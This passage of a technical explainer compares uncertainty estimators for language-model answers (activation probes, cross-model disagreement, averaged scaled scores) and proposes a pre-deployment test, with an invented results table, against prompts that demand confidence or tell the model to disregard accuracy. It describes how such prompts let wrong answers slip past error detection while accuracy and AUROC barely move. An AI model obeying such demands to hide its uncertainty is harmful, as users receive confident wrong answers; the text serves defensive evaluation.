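The combined score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of the 12 pairings and a lower one in 7. AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.910 for Qwen on TriviaQA but fell from 0.772 to 0.628 for Ministral, a Mistral model, on the harder medical set. Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far the actual error rates were from those targets. The combined score came closer than semantic entropy in 5 pairings and missed by more in 7. Each test set had only about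 150 questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The probe reads the model's activations after the whole prompt, just before the answer begins, so a hostile instruction may affect it directly. SAPLMA, a similar classifier, belongs to a family of methods that was less resilient than agreement in the 2025 experiment. Adding prompts that demand confidence to the probe's training data might help.

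The probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but it needs access to the model's activations, so an outside user can't use one on a commercial model. Phillips and colleagues trained each probe on about 700 answers labelled right or wrong.

### Comparing answers from different models

When a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, a different model may disagree with it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure this with a similarity $s$ between answers, where 1 means the same meaning:

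$$U_{\text{self}}=1-\overline{s}(\text{own},\text{own}),\qquad U_{\text{total}}=1-\overline{s}(\text{own},\text{others})$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of answers. Suppose one model always answers "Paris" to the Olympic question, while three of four other models always answer "Athens" and the fourth always answers "Paris". Then $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0 but $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.75, so a score based on the first model alone would miss the error.

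The main tests compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one model, so both methods used the same number. On average, the comparison across models gave a higher AUROC on all ten question sets, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on the three sets with the largest gains. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was still not far above chance.

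The method works best when a question has one right answer that the models phrase similarly. Two good summaries can differ a lot, so disagreement doesn't necessarily indicate an error. The method also fails when models share a misconception, which is likely if they learned from similar data.

Comparing answers across models looks promising against a demand for confidence, because the operator can send the other models only the question, so that the demand affects just one model's answers. If every model receives the demand, each may state its own guess confidently, and different guesses would still reveal a problem. But the demand may also make one model's answers longer and more emphatic, which could make them less similar to the others even when the facts agree.

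The operator has to run or pay for several models, though smaller ones may be enough. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with just one other model, less than half its size, still improved AUROC.

### Averaging many estimators

If different estimators make different mistakes, their average may be better than any one of them. Bakman and colleagues combined all the estimators available for each model. The scores have very different ranges, so they first put each estimator's score $s_i$ on a common scale, using its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on 100 questions:

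$$s_i'=\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Unless the estimators' scores are scaled first, the estimator with the largest numbers can dominate. Taking the highest unscaled score gave a PRR of only 0.09 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA.

| PRR on ordinary prompts | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single estimator | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
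| Plain average of scaled scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Best of 17 ways to combine them | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The plain average beat the best single estimator in only one of the four columns. The best result for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA came from a linear model trained on questions with known answers, while the averages reached 0.79 at most. The last row is also somewhat optimistic because it shows the best of 17 methods, picked after the results were known. However, an operator can't know in advance which single estimator will be best, and an average avoids that choice.

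Bakman and colleagues don't report combining the estimators under the confidence-demanding prompts. Averaging reduces errors that are independent, but one prompt disturbs many estimators at once. If $K$ scaled scores each carry an error with variance $v$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error in their average has variance

$$\frac{v}{K}\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)$$

Averaging seven estimators, each with error variance $v$, gives an error variance of $0.14v$ if their errors are independent but $0.83v$ if the correlation between them is 0.8. Seven of the 16 estimators for GPT-4o-mini use token probabilities, so a plain average gives 44% of the weight to the family that the prompt hurt most. Averaging only the agreement-based estimators might be more robust to such prompts, but it would lose some of the variety that makes averaging useful.

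The full set of estimators also requires many model calls. For GPT-4o-mini, it takes about 18 per question if the estimators share one set of samples: one for the answer, five for the samples, ten to write and answer Self-Detection's paraphrases, and two for self-checking. Leaving out Self-Detection would remove more than half of these calls.

### A test before deployment

Because there is so little direct evidence, an operator should test its own system. The test needs about 1,000 questions with known answers, taken from real use where possible. The operator sets the confidence threshold using ordinary prompts and keeps it fixed. It then runs every question with and without a demand for confidence, generating and grading new answers each time.

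The operator should test several demands for confidence, including any request for a confident tone that its own instructions already contain, a plain demand like the one used on Llama-3-8B, and one that tells the model to disregard accuracy. It should also test a neutral instruction for comparison and count refusals separately.

The results for one demand might look like this invented example:

| Measure | Without the demand | With the demand |
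|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 20 |
| Right answers | 740 | 750 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 230 |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 78.7% | 76.5% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Errors caught at the fixed threshold | 160 (80%) | 92 (40%) |
| Right answers flagged | 222 (30%) | 75 (10%) |
| Wrong answers that reach users | 40 | 138 |

The demand lets more than three times as many wrong answers reach users, but someone who saw only accuracy and AUROC would miss this because both hardly changed. Since the confidence scores still rank answers about as well as before, a new threshold could catch most of these errors again. If AUROC had fallen to 0.60, the operator would need a different estimator or one of the other countermeasures.

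With 200 wrong answers in each run, a difference of about 8 percentage points in the share of errors caught is too large to attribute to chance. Detecting smaller differences requires more questions.

The operator can also watch for such a shift after launch. In the example, the share of answers flagged falls from 41% to 17%, a drop the operator can see in live traffic without grading any answers. If only a few users send the demand, the overall share will barely move, so the operator should track the share separately for each user or document source.
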